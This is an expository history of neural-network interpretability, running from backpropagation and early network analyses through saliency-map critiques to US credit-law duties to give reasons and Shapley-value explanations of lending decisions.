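As in Bank B's network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. Without this nonlinearity, the output would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum, so the network could do no more than a one-line formula like Dressel and Farid's.

Suppose the bank's records include an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 who repaid the loan, so the output should be 1. The first hidden unit gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, the second gives −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and the output is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The usual measure of error is half the squared difference, which here is ½ × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

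Backpropagation calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the output and works back.

1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error.
2. For each weight into the output, the procedure multiplies this slope by the value of the hidden unit it comes from: −0.6 × 1.0 = −0.6 and −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3.
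3. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the slope by the weight leading from that unit to the output: −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36 and −0.6 × −0.4 = 0.24.
4. For each weight into a hidden unit, it multiplies that unit's slope by the input: −0.36 and −0.72 for the first unit, 0.24 and 0.48 for the second.
5. It moves every weight a small step against its slope, here by a tenth of it.

| Weight | Before | After |
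|---|---|---|
| Income to unit 1 | 0.40 | 0.436 |
| Years employed to unit 1 | 0.30 | 0.372 |
| Income to unit 2 | −0.20 | −0.224 |
| Years employed to unit 2 | 0.35 | 0.302 |
| Unit 1 to output | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Unit 2 to output | −0.40 | −0.37 |

With the new weights, the output for this applicant is 0.64, which is closer to 1. The procedure then does the same for the other records, and goes through the whole set hundreds or thousands of times. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Their units used a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the cut-off at zero. They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants of the method independently.

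Nobody at the bank writes the resulting rule. The weight from years employed to the second unit fell from 0.35 to 0.302, but no one decided that long service should count for less there, and the next record may raise the weight again. The rule is also hard to state afterwards, because the effect of income (x₁) varies between applicants. For this applicant, a small increase in x₁ raises the output by about 0.37 times that increase, with 0.66 × 0.436 coming through the first unit and −0.37 × −0.224 through the second. For an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the second unit's sum is negative, so the unit contributes nothing and the figure is only 0.29. Two hidden units can be on or off in at most four combinations, but a large network has too many combinations to list, and income may have a different effect in each.

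### Turing's remark about the teacher

Turing (1950) suggested that, instead of programming an adult mind, people should program something like a child's mind and educate it. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behavior to some extent.

Turing contrasted the teacher's ignorance of what happens inside a learning machine with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He used the contrast to answer critics who held that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. This, he replied, is a strange thing to hold about a machine whose own teacher cannot follow it. The ignorance was a consequence of learning, and it helped his case. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls Turing fascinated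 by it, which may be true, but Turing does not recommend it in the essay. A few pages earlier, he counts it as an advantage over evolution that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it.

Turing's 1948 report supports the same reading. Copeland and Proudfoot quote his plan to let a simulated network run for a while and then break in as a kind of "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made. They also identify the machine that he said he had taught a few things as a table of numbered states with blanks in it, not a neural network. When the machine reached a blank, it filled it with a random, tentative entry. A reward made all tentative entries permanent, and a punishment erased them. Turing worked on such machines on paper and could read the table at any point, so he had had little chance to experience the problem he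 predicted in 1950, that a teacher would often not know what was happening inside a learning machine.

### David Beer's thesis

The British sociologist David Beer argues in a 2023 article for The Conversation, which draws on his book about algorithmic thinking, that neural networks are opaque for reasons beyond their complexity and corporate secrecy. He sees in their history "a long-held pursuit of the unexplainable", in which people took more opaque systems to be more advanced. If he is right, the builders of neural networks generally meant them to be unexplainable.

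His evidence comes mostly from the field's pioneers, many of whom gave interviews in the 1990s for the oral history *Talking Nets* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1998). The earliest episode dates from 1956, when Jack Cowan, later a mathematical biologist in Chicago, visited Wilfred Taylor in London and saw a learning machine that Taylor had built by hand from analogue circuits over several years. Cowan asked how it worked, but Taylor could not tell him. Cowan concluded that Taylor did not really understand it himself, and added that the published papers had never made it clear either.

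So at least one early machine was a black box to its own builder, though Taylor may not have wanted it to be. Cowan disliked its opacity and recalls wondering whether there was "something fishy" about the machine. *Machine to copy brain's methods*, a 1960 report in the magazine Panorama, describes a large computer that Taylor was still building at University College London, which may therefore have been a successor to the one Cowan saw. The group wanted it chiefly to test theories of how the brain learns. About 4,000 electronic tubes would act as nerve cells, and the machine would read letters and name them through a loudspeaker. Taylor's theory was that it would learn because signals passing through a junction between cells change how strongly the junction passes on later signals. He also planned to put electronic counters throughout the apparatus to show investigators how long it took to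 reach an answer and how strong the answer was.

The parts of Taylor's assembly were clear enough for Rosenblatt, a rival, to compare them with his own. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Rosenblatt wrote that his model of a neuron was very similar to Taylor's, except that Taylor's stored its memory in the threshold at which a unit responds and his own stored it in the strength of the unit's output. Taylor could not explain the behaviour of the whole assembly, but Cowan seems not to have held this against him. In *An Interview with Jack Cowan* (Husbands, 2008), Cowan names Taylor first among the people whose company he found inspiring that year.

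Beer also cites David Rumelhart, the psychologist who later helped to make backpropagation known. Speaking of the models that he and Jay McClelland had built on a computer after long hours of tinkering, Rumelhart said "we just didn't understand them", and that they did not know why the models worked or failed. Anderson and Rosenfeld (1993) recorded the conversation, *Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, on 30 March 1993. Rumelhart seems to be describing an obstacle. In a profile by the Golden Goose Award, McClelland remembers being impressed by Rumelhart's ability to turn vague ideas into explicit models, so that people could fully explore what the ideas implied. Their best-known joint model from those years, of how people recognise words, did not learn, and they chose its connection strengths themselves. The interactions among large numbers of simple units could puzzle even people who had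 set all the connection strengths by hand.

Beer's third argument is that the builders modeled their machines on the brain, which nobody understood, and so copied its mystery into them. He cites Carver Mead, an engineer who liked the image of the mind as an iceberg mostly under water, and James Anderson, who remarked in 1998 that the main discovery of brain research seemed to be how little anyone knew.

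People usually model something unknown in order to understand it. Cowan recounts in *Neural networks* that McCulloch spent some twenty years looking for the simplest mental event, and found it in the nerve cell, which either fires or does not. He and Pitts wrote their 1943 networks in the notation of logic, and each unit had a definite logical task. In Cowan's view, they had shown that a rigorous theory of the mind was possible. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the mind no longer "goes more ghostly than a ghost".

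Stephen Grossberg, whom Beer also cites, describes a similar wish in his interview with Anderson and Rosenfeld. As a student in 1957 and 1958, he read experiments in which people memorised lists, and wanted to know why the middle of a list is harder to learn than the ends. He tried to derive the pattern of errors from the statistical learning theory of the day. After much work he got a formula that was pages long, but he threw it out because the results were "uninterpretable and meaningless", which suggests that he was not trying to build something unexplainable. He replaced it with a network of equations for short-term and long-term memory, and then worried because he could not prove anything about how they behaved.

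Beer's argument is stronger on adaptation. Mead called it "the whole game", because the real world is too variable for fixed instructions. Grossberg wanted systems that adjust quickly and stably to a changing world, and the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen said in 1993 that his dream was a self-organising system. A machine that adapts without instructions is partly opaque because nobody has specified in advance what it will do. Yet Kohonen wanted the network to make other machines easier to understand. His example was a monitoring panel for an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station, which would let people see at once what condition the machine was in.

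Neural networks also had critics, who did not see opacity as a strength. Bau writes that Marvin Minsky, a leader of the rival school that programmed with explicit symbols, steered funding away from neural networks in the 1970s because he wanted human intention, logic and interpretability at the centre of AI. Cowan told Husbands that the damage came instead from a 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert claimed that nobody could solve the problem of training perceptrons.

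The record therefore supports a weaker claim than Beer's. The early builders tolerated opacity for the sake of adaptation or a theory of the brain, but none of Beer's examples shows someone choosing a less readable system when a more readable one would have worked as well. This judgement rests on few witnesses, most of whom were speaking from memory decades later. Mendon-Plasek (2023) argues in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that historians have hardly examined how researchers justified machine learning before the 1980s. He presents the machine learning of the early 1950s partly as a "remedy for the unforeseen", which is closer to Mead's reason than to Beer's.

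### Builders who examined their networks

What researchers did after training their networks is better evidence of how they regarded opacity than what they said later. From 1986 on, many of them looked inside their trained networks, which they would have had no reason to do if they had wanted the networks to stay opaque. The paper that made backpropagation famous contains two examples.

In the first, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a row of six ones and zeros is symmetrical, so that its right half mirrors its left. The network had two hidden units and learned from all 64 possible rows, which it went through 1,425 times. The three researchers then read the weights. Those leading from the six inputs to the first hidden unit were in roughly these proportions:

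4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4

Each weight has a counterpart of the same size and opposite sign on the other side of the middle. For the symmetrical row 1 0 1 1 0 1, the sum is 4 + 2 − 2 − 4 = 0. For the asymmetrical row 1 0 1 0 0 1, it is 4 + 2 − 4 = 2. Because the sizes are 1, 2 and 4, each of the eight possible left halves gives a different sum, and only its mirror image can cancel it. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so whenever the sum is not zero, one of the two units switches on and suppresses the output. When the row is symmetrical, both stay off and the output unit switches on by default.

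That explanation is complete, and a reader can check it by hand. Nobody programmed the method, but the researchers could state it exactly once they found it. A trained network can thus be interpretable if it is small and the task has a neat solution.

The second network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people in each. It received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it got the other four right. When they displayed the weights from the people to a group of six hidden units, they saw that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information, since each person was represented by a separate unit.

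To make these weights easier to interpret, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. Weights that did nothing to reduce the error shrank toward zero, and the size of those that remained showed how useful they were. They altered the training so that people could read the result, which is the kind of design choice that meets the second of the four checks. However, they did this for researchers, and it required only a small sacrifice. The three wrote that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible account of how brains learn, although Bau describes them as searching for a plausible computational model of the brain. They were more interested in what representations a network would form, which they could learn only by examining the network.

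In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a much larger network, NETtalk, to turn written English into speech sounds. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and more than 18,000 weights, too many to read one by one, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked instead at how the hidden units behaved. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged each unit's activity over the words in which the pairing occurred, which gave a list of 80 numbers. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the two most similar lists until it had built a tree.

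The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Among the vowels, letter-sound pairings that shared a letter tended to group together, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were entirely different, but the trees were nearly the same. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a network by reading its weights, because two networks can do the same job in much the same way even when their weights look nothing alike. The tree shows how the network organises its task in general, but not why NETtalk mispronounced a particular word.

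Shultz and Elman later wrote that diagrams of the weights occasionally gave an insight, but mostly showed how complicated the pattern was and how much it varied from one network to another. They said that statistical analysis of the hidden units had been somewhat more effective.

Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a neural network that learned to steer from camera images of the road while he drove. He told the journalist Davide Castelvecchi, for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, that in 1991 the network was driving a military Humvee when the vehicle came to a bridge and suddenly swerved. He grabbed the wheel in time, but he needed to know why the network had failed. In the laboratory, he tested it on many different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge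 had no grass.

Pomerleau says that opening the black box was part of his thesis. He had already written about the subject for a computer magazine in *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (Touretzky and Pomerleau, 1989), and *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993) presented a method for it. His experience also shows that such explanations could be hard to obtain. He discovered that the network was following grass only after a near-accident and a long series of tests, and a passenger in the Humvee would have had no warning of this.

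In the 1990s other researchers tried to turn trained networks back into rules of the kind MYCIN had used. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik grouped weights of similar size leading into each unit and replaced each weight with its group's average. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs have weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and the unit switches on above 3. With all three weights set to 2, the unit becomes the rule "if at least two of these three conditions are true". The method worked best on networks that Towell and Shavlik had built from a rough set of expert rules before training, so that each unit already had a meaning.

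Mark Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped that requirement. Their program, TREPAN, ran thousands of cases through a trained network, recorded the outputs and fitted a decision tree to them. The tree was a surrogate, with the same weakness as Bank B's rule list. Craven and Shavlik judged the trees by their size and by how often they agreed with the network. Neither measure shows whether a doctor or a loan applicant could have used the trees.

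### AlexNet

The networks in all this work had at most tens of thousands of weights. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network with 60 million weights in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, now called AlexNet, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Hinton was also one of the three who had examined the symmetry network in 1986.

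It was a convolutional network. Its first layer had 96 small filters, each a grid of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The program slid every filter across the picture and computed a weighted sum at each position, so a filter for a diagonal edge, for example, would respond wherever such an edge appeared. Four more layers of filters processed the results, followed by three ordinary layers in which every unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. The units used the same cut-off at zero as the loan example, because it made training several times faster.

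The contest allowed five guesses per photograph. A version of AlexNet that averaged several networks missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. No earlier result had persuaded so many people that large networks were worth working with.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton said they wanted to improve object recognition through larger datasets, more powerful models and better protection against overfitting, which is when a model memorises its examples instead of learning from them. They set no goal of explaining the network's answers. By the first of the four checks, they did not intend AlexNet to be explainable, though they did not advertise its lack of explainability either.

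"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) briefly examines what its network had learned. It shows the 96 first-layer filters, most of which had come to detect edges and stripes at various angles or blobs of colour. The network ran on two graphics processors, and the filters on one were largely insensitive to colour, while most on the other were tuned to it. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the starting weights. The paper also shows, for a few test photographs, the training photographs that produced the most similar activity in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of an elephant, these were other elephants in different poses, though the pictures had little in common pixel by pixel.

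The first-layer filters are easy to read because they work directly on pixels and can be printed as small pictures. They contain about 35,000 of the 60 million weights, or 0.06%. A filter in the third layer takes its input from other filters, so printing its weights shows nothing a person would recognise.

The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest was not a readable program either. It averaged several classifiers, each of which worked on long lists of numbers that a fixed procedure had computed from the image. Engineers could say more about the parts of that procedure because people had designed it, but no user could have followed how the system labelled a photograph. Image recognition therefore gave up less readability in 2012 than people usually suppose. The change mattered more later, when people applied neural networks in areas such as medicine and lending, where readable models existed.

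### Explanations added after 2012

Within a year, researchers were building tools to explain networks like AlexNet from the outside. Most of the tools described below are now of historical interest, and later work has corrected several of them.

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus began *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by observing that nobody clearly understood why such networks performed so well or how to improve them. They took a unit in a higher layer, found the photographs that activated it most strongly, and ran its activity backwards through the layers to produce an image of the pattern it had responded to. Units in the second layer responded to corners and simple textures, those in the third to more complex patterns such as mesh, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as dogs or keyboards. In another test, they slid a grey square over a photograph of a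 dog and recorded how the network's confidence changed. The probability of the correct breed fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, so the network was not relying on the background alone.

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to find a fault in AlexNet's design. Some first-layer filters had learned almost nothing, and the second layer contained distorted patterns because the first moved across the image in steps that were too large. They made the filters smaller and halved the step, and a single network's error fell by 1.7 percentage points. The tool's first success, like that of MYCIN's RULE command, was in helping engineers find faults.

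Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed a simpler method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Their saliency map uses backpropagation to compute, for each pixel, how much the score for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly:

saliency of a pixel = size of (change in score ÷ small change in the pixel)

A program displays the results as a heat map, with the pixels that matter most in bright colours. For the first applicant in the loan example, the map would consist of two numbers, 0.37 for income and 0.13 for years employed. For the second it would be 0.29 and 0.25. The map accurately shows the effect of tiny changes to one case, but not what would happen after a large change, when other units switch on or off.

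Raw maps of this kind look noisy, and researchers soon produced variants with cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the cleaner pictures depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map of what the network has learned should change drastically. In a second test, they trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise individual examples.

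The plain saliency map passed, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions by using the last layer of filters. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two of the methods with the sharpest pictures, failed because their maps stayed nearly the same when the upper layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without identifying objects. A network that cannot recognise birds would therefore produce nearly the same brightly coloured outline of a bird as one that can, yet a person who sees the outline assumes that the network used it to recognise the bird.

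In the same year, Weili Nie and colleagues gave a mathematical reason in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showing that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the input image. The backwards method that Zeiler and Fergus used does the same, so their pictures are weaker evidence about what units detect than they appeared to be in 2013. This objection does not apply to the grey-square test, because it measures the network's actual output.

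Researchers had been pleased to find single units that responded to one kind of thing, such as cats. DeepMind (2018) deleted units one at a time and in groups to measure the effect on a network's performance, and found that these readable units were no more important than the confusing ones. An explanation built from the readable units could therefore leave out much of what the network was doing. According to Scientific American, Jeff Clune's group had already shown in 2014 that people can produce patterns of wavy lines or stripes that a network labels as a starfish or a school bus, and that the same patterns often fooled networks trained on other data.

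The sanity checks have since been criticised too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that maps with no information in them can score well on the random-weights test, and that randomising the upper layers leaves more of the network's activity intact than one would think. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, though failing it may still be a reason for suspicion. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that for reasonably flexible models, some of the most popular methods, including Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model would behave if an input changed. Ana would want this kind of information from Bank B, to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision.

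DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the largest attempt to test explanations on people. Its explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded eleven teams to build systems that explained themselves, and another group to study the psychology of explanation. David Gunning and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* that in some projects, training a system to produce explanations gave it extra guidance and improved its performance, although DARPA had expected more explainable models to be less accurate.

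The results with users were mixed. People preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions, much as the doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey had said they would. But explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and an explanation that took too much effort to read could make them do worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and purpose.

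Later experiments have clarified when explanations help people catch an AI's errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people do tasks such as judging the tone of reviews, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and the human-AI teams did no better than with the AI's confidence score alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which people solved mazes with an AI that proposed an exit. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposal quick to check, for instance by highlighting the route. They did not bother to check explanations that took as much work to verify as solving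 the maze.

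## Credit scoring and the legal duty to give reasons

Researchers added most explanation tools to neural networks after the networks already worked, and nobody was required to use them. But since the late 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons to applicants they turn down for credit, whatever method they used to decide. Lenders were already scoring applicants by formula when Congress imposed this duty, so the builders of scoring systems had to plan for explanation.

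### A points scorecard

Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded the company now called FICO in 1956 and soon began selling scoring systems to lenders. The classic product is the scorecard, a table that gives points for each answer on an application. The invented scorecard below has three factors, while a real one might have a dozen.

| Factor | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
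| Time in current job | Under 1 year | 10 |
| | 1 to 5 years | 25 |
| | Over 5 years | 45 |
| Card balances as a share of card limits | Over 75% | 20 |
| | 30% to 75% | 35 |
| | Under 30% | 55 |
| Late payments in the last two years | Two or more | 15 |
| | One | 50 |
| | None | 60 |

The lender approves anyone with at least 125 points. Ben has been in his job for eight months, owes 80% of his card limits and has paid late once. He gets 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 points, and the lender refuses him.

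The points come from records of past loans. A statistician fits a model in which the logarithm of the odds of repayment is a sum of separate contributions, one for each factor, and then rescales these to convenient whole numbers. Suppose 20 points double the odds, and applicants exactly at the pass mark repay 20 times for every default. Ben is 45 points short, so his odds are

20 ÷ 2^(45/20) ≈ 4.2 repayments for every default

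A scorecard is an additive model, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions. Anyone with the table can see how a score was calculated, and a clerk in the 1960s could calculate one with a pencil. That convenience is enough to explain the format, which was in use well before lenders had a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. However, lenders kept their tables secret, as Northpointe later did with the COMPAS formula.

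### The 1976 amendments

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for "adverse action". The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines the term to include refusing credit, closing a customer's account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit, with some exceptions.

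The Senate committee stated its purposes at the time in a report, quoted at the start of *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's journal Consumer Compliance Outlook. The committee thought lenders would be discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". It also expected refused applicants to learn where their credit was weak. Its examples of useful reasons were a short time living in the area, a recent change of job and finances that were already overstretched. The report is the kind of evidence needed for the first of the four checks on intent, but it shows the aim of legislators rather than of the people who built scorecards.

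The Federal Reserve Board had to turn the duty into detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent banks the Board's draft in July 1976, in *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments*, with a hearing in August and comments due by 1 September. Regulation B now requires the statement to be specific and give the principal reason or reasons. A lender does not comply by telling applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter telling Ben that he had scored 80 and needed 125 would be accurate but insufficient.

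A lender with a secret scorecard could easily meet this requirement, because it only has to identify the factors behind a particular refusal and does not have to publish the points. The rule thus makes the decision less opaque to the applicant without requiring the kind of disclosure that Loomis wanted from Northpointe.

Regulation B also sets a statistical standard. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a scoring system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable recent period. The lender must validate the system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The definition doesn't require the system to add up points, so a neural network could qualify, as long as the lender can say why it refused an applicant.

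### Choosing the principal reasons

Ben lost points on all three factors, so the lender needs a way to decide which losses mattered most. The Federal Reserve Board addressed this problem in a 1982 interpretation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over most of Regulation B in 2011, now covers it in the official commentary on the regulation.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods for choosing which reasons to give a refused applicant. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. In the second, the lender uses the average for all applicants instead. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one.

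For Ben, the two might come out as follows.

| Factor | Ben | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 10 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Card balances | 20 | 40 | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Late payments | 50 | 55 | 5 | 45 | none |

Under the first method, the lender would report Ben's time in his job and then his card balances, and could reasonably leave out the late payment. Under the second, card balances come first, and the late payment is not a shortfall because Ben did better on it than the average applicant. The application, the scorecard and the decision are the same in both cases. Both letters would be true because they differ in whom they compare Ben with, but neither would tell him which comparison the lender had used.

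Under the commentary, the reasons in the letter must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the lender refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

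The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was the actual reason, even though the applicant may not see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

Much of this information comes as reason codes, standard short statements of the factors that lowered a person's credit score. When a lender relies on a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that hurt it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. These codes explain the bureau's score, which may be only one factor in the lender's decision. Under the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the lender's separate duty to explain the refusal.

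### When factors interact

Both official methods depend on each factor having its own points. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a model that has learned that high card balances are almost harmless for people in long-held jobs but a serious warning for people who have just started one. With only these two factors, its scores might be:

| | Low balances | High balances |
|---|---|---|
| Long time in job | 100 | 95 |
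| Short time in job | 90 | 40 |

Ben is in the bottom right cell, with a score of 40, 60 points below the best cell. His short time in the job doesn't have a fixed effect on his score. It lowers the score by 10 points if his balances are low and by 55 if they are high. High balances lower the score by 5 points if he has been in the job a long time and by 50 if he hasn't. Starting from the best cell and changing one factor at a time gives losses of 10 and 5, which explain only 15 of the 60 points. Starting from Ben's cell and improving one factor at a time gives gains of 55 and 50, which add up to far more than 60.

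The Shapley values that Bank B could compute for Ana avoid this problem, because they always add up to the whole difference. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula behind them in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. For a model with n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have a baseline applicant's values. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. With two factors there are two orderings, so each fraction is ½.

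Take the best cell, 100, as the baseline. The shares are then:

- time in job: ½ × (90 − 100) + ½ × (40 − 95) = −32.5
- card balances: ½ × (95 − 100) + ½ × (40 − 90) = −27.5

Together they account for the full 60 points, and time in the job is the first reason. But a lender could also compare Ben with an applicant who has a long time in the job and high balances, and who scores 95. Ben differs from that applicant only in time in the job, so that factor receives all 55 points. If the baseline is instead someone with a short time in the job and low balances, who scores 90, the balances receive all 50 points. The formula is the same each time, but changing the baseline changes which reason the letter lists first.

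Lenders usually average over many baseline applicants, but they still have to choose which applicants to include. Suppose half of one comparison group are in the best cell and the other half have a long time in the job with high balances. Ben then loses an average of 43.75 points for his time in the job and 13.75 for his balances. If instead a fifth of the group are in the best cell and the rest have a short time in the job with low balances, he loses an average of 6.5 points for his time in the job and 45.5 for his balances. The principal reason changes from his time in the job to his balances.

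For an ordinary scorecard, the Shapley value is the shortfall. A factor is worth the same number of points whatever the other answers are, so every order gives the same result. Compared with the average applicant near the pass mark, Ben's Shapley values are −25, −20 and −5, as in the first official method. The second method does the same calculation but uses all applicants as the baseline. Shapley values therefore extend the official methods to models with interactions, but the disagreement about which comparison group to use remains and is often larger.

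The law on such extensions is less clear than the mathematics. The commentary allows other methods if they produce results substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes. But when a model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, neither of those two methods produces a result for comparison.

The program can take the baseline values from any other applicants, or only from those who resemble Ben on the factors it has already included. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) showed that the second approach can assign importance to a factor the model never uses, because that factor is correlated with one it does use. A lender that relied on this approach could send Ben a reason that its system had not scored, which the commentary forbids.

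### Neural networks with reason codes

Before Shapley tools became popular, scorecard builders dealt with interactions by dividing applicants into groups and building a separate scorecard for each. In the two-factor example, people with a short time in the job would get a card that deducts 50 points for high balances, and everyone else a card that deducts 5. Each card is easy to read, and the official methods work on it. But Ben's short time in the job, which put him on the harsher card, does not appear as a shortfall on that card, so a lender that looks only at the card's points would leave out one of the two causes of his refusal.

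Another approach is to constrain a neural network while training it. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax introduced NeuroDecision, a scoring technology built on networks in which each input can push the score in only one direction. If lower card balances raise one applicant's score, they can never reduce another's. One simple way to guarantee this is to code every input so that higher values are better, and to forbid negative weights. That rule would have excluded the weights of −0.20 and −0.40 in the small loan network trained by hand earlier.

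With such a network, a lender can set each factor in Ben's application to its best value, one at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and rank the factors by how much the score rises. Each factor's best value is at the same end of the scale for everyone, so the lender never has to tell one applicant that a balance was too high and another that it was too low.

The constraint meets the second check on intent, because engineers imposed it so that the network could produce reasons. It can also reduce accuracy, which is the concern of the third check. If people who never use their cards repay slightly less often than people who use them a little, a network that must always give lower balances better scores cannot learn this unless someone recodes the input by hand. The loss depends on how common such reversals are in the lender's data.

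The constraint does not solve the problem of interactions. In the two-factor table, a shorter time in the job always lowers the score, as do higher balances. A constrained network could therefore produce exactly those four numbers, and the ranking would still depend on the baseline.

### FICO's 2018 challenge

In 2018 FICO, together with Google and several universities, held a competition to test how well researchers could explain credit models. FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, a type of loan secured on a house. Teams had to predict whether each borrower would fall seriously behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions. The organisers expected teams to build a black-box model and then explain it.

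*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) recounts how a team from Duke University compared black-box and interpretable models on the data and found their accuracy less than one percentage point apart. The team therefore submitted a model that people could read directly. It grouped the applicant's details into ten subjects, computed a risk score for each, and combined the scores into a final one. A user could open any subject to see what had raised its score.

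Although the competition was about explaining black boxes, an IBM team won it with a readable model, a short set of if-then rules that an optimisation program had selected from a very large number of possible rules. The Duke team received a separate award from FICO for a fully transparent model.

The data made this easier because they consisted of 23 summaries of each applicant, such as the percentage of payments the person had not missed, rather than raw records. Credit bureaus had refined summaries of this kind for decades. One of the 23 was an overall risk estimate from outside the dataset. A readable rule that uses this estimate explains the decision only in part, because it doesn't show how the estimate was calculated. The result is good evidence that lenders can do without black boxes on data like these, but weaker evidence about models that use raw bank transactions.

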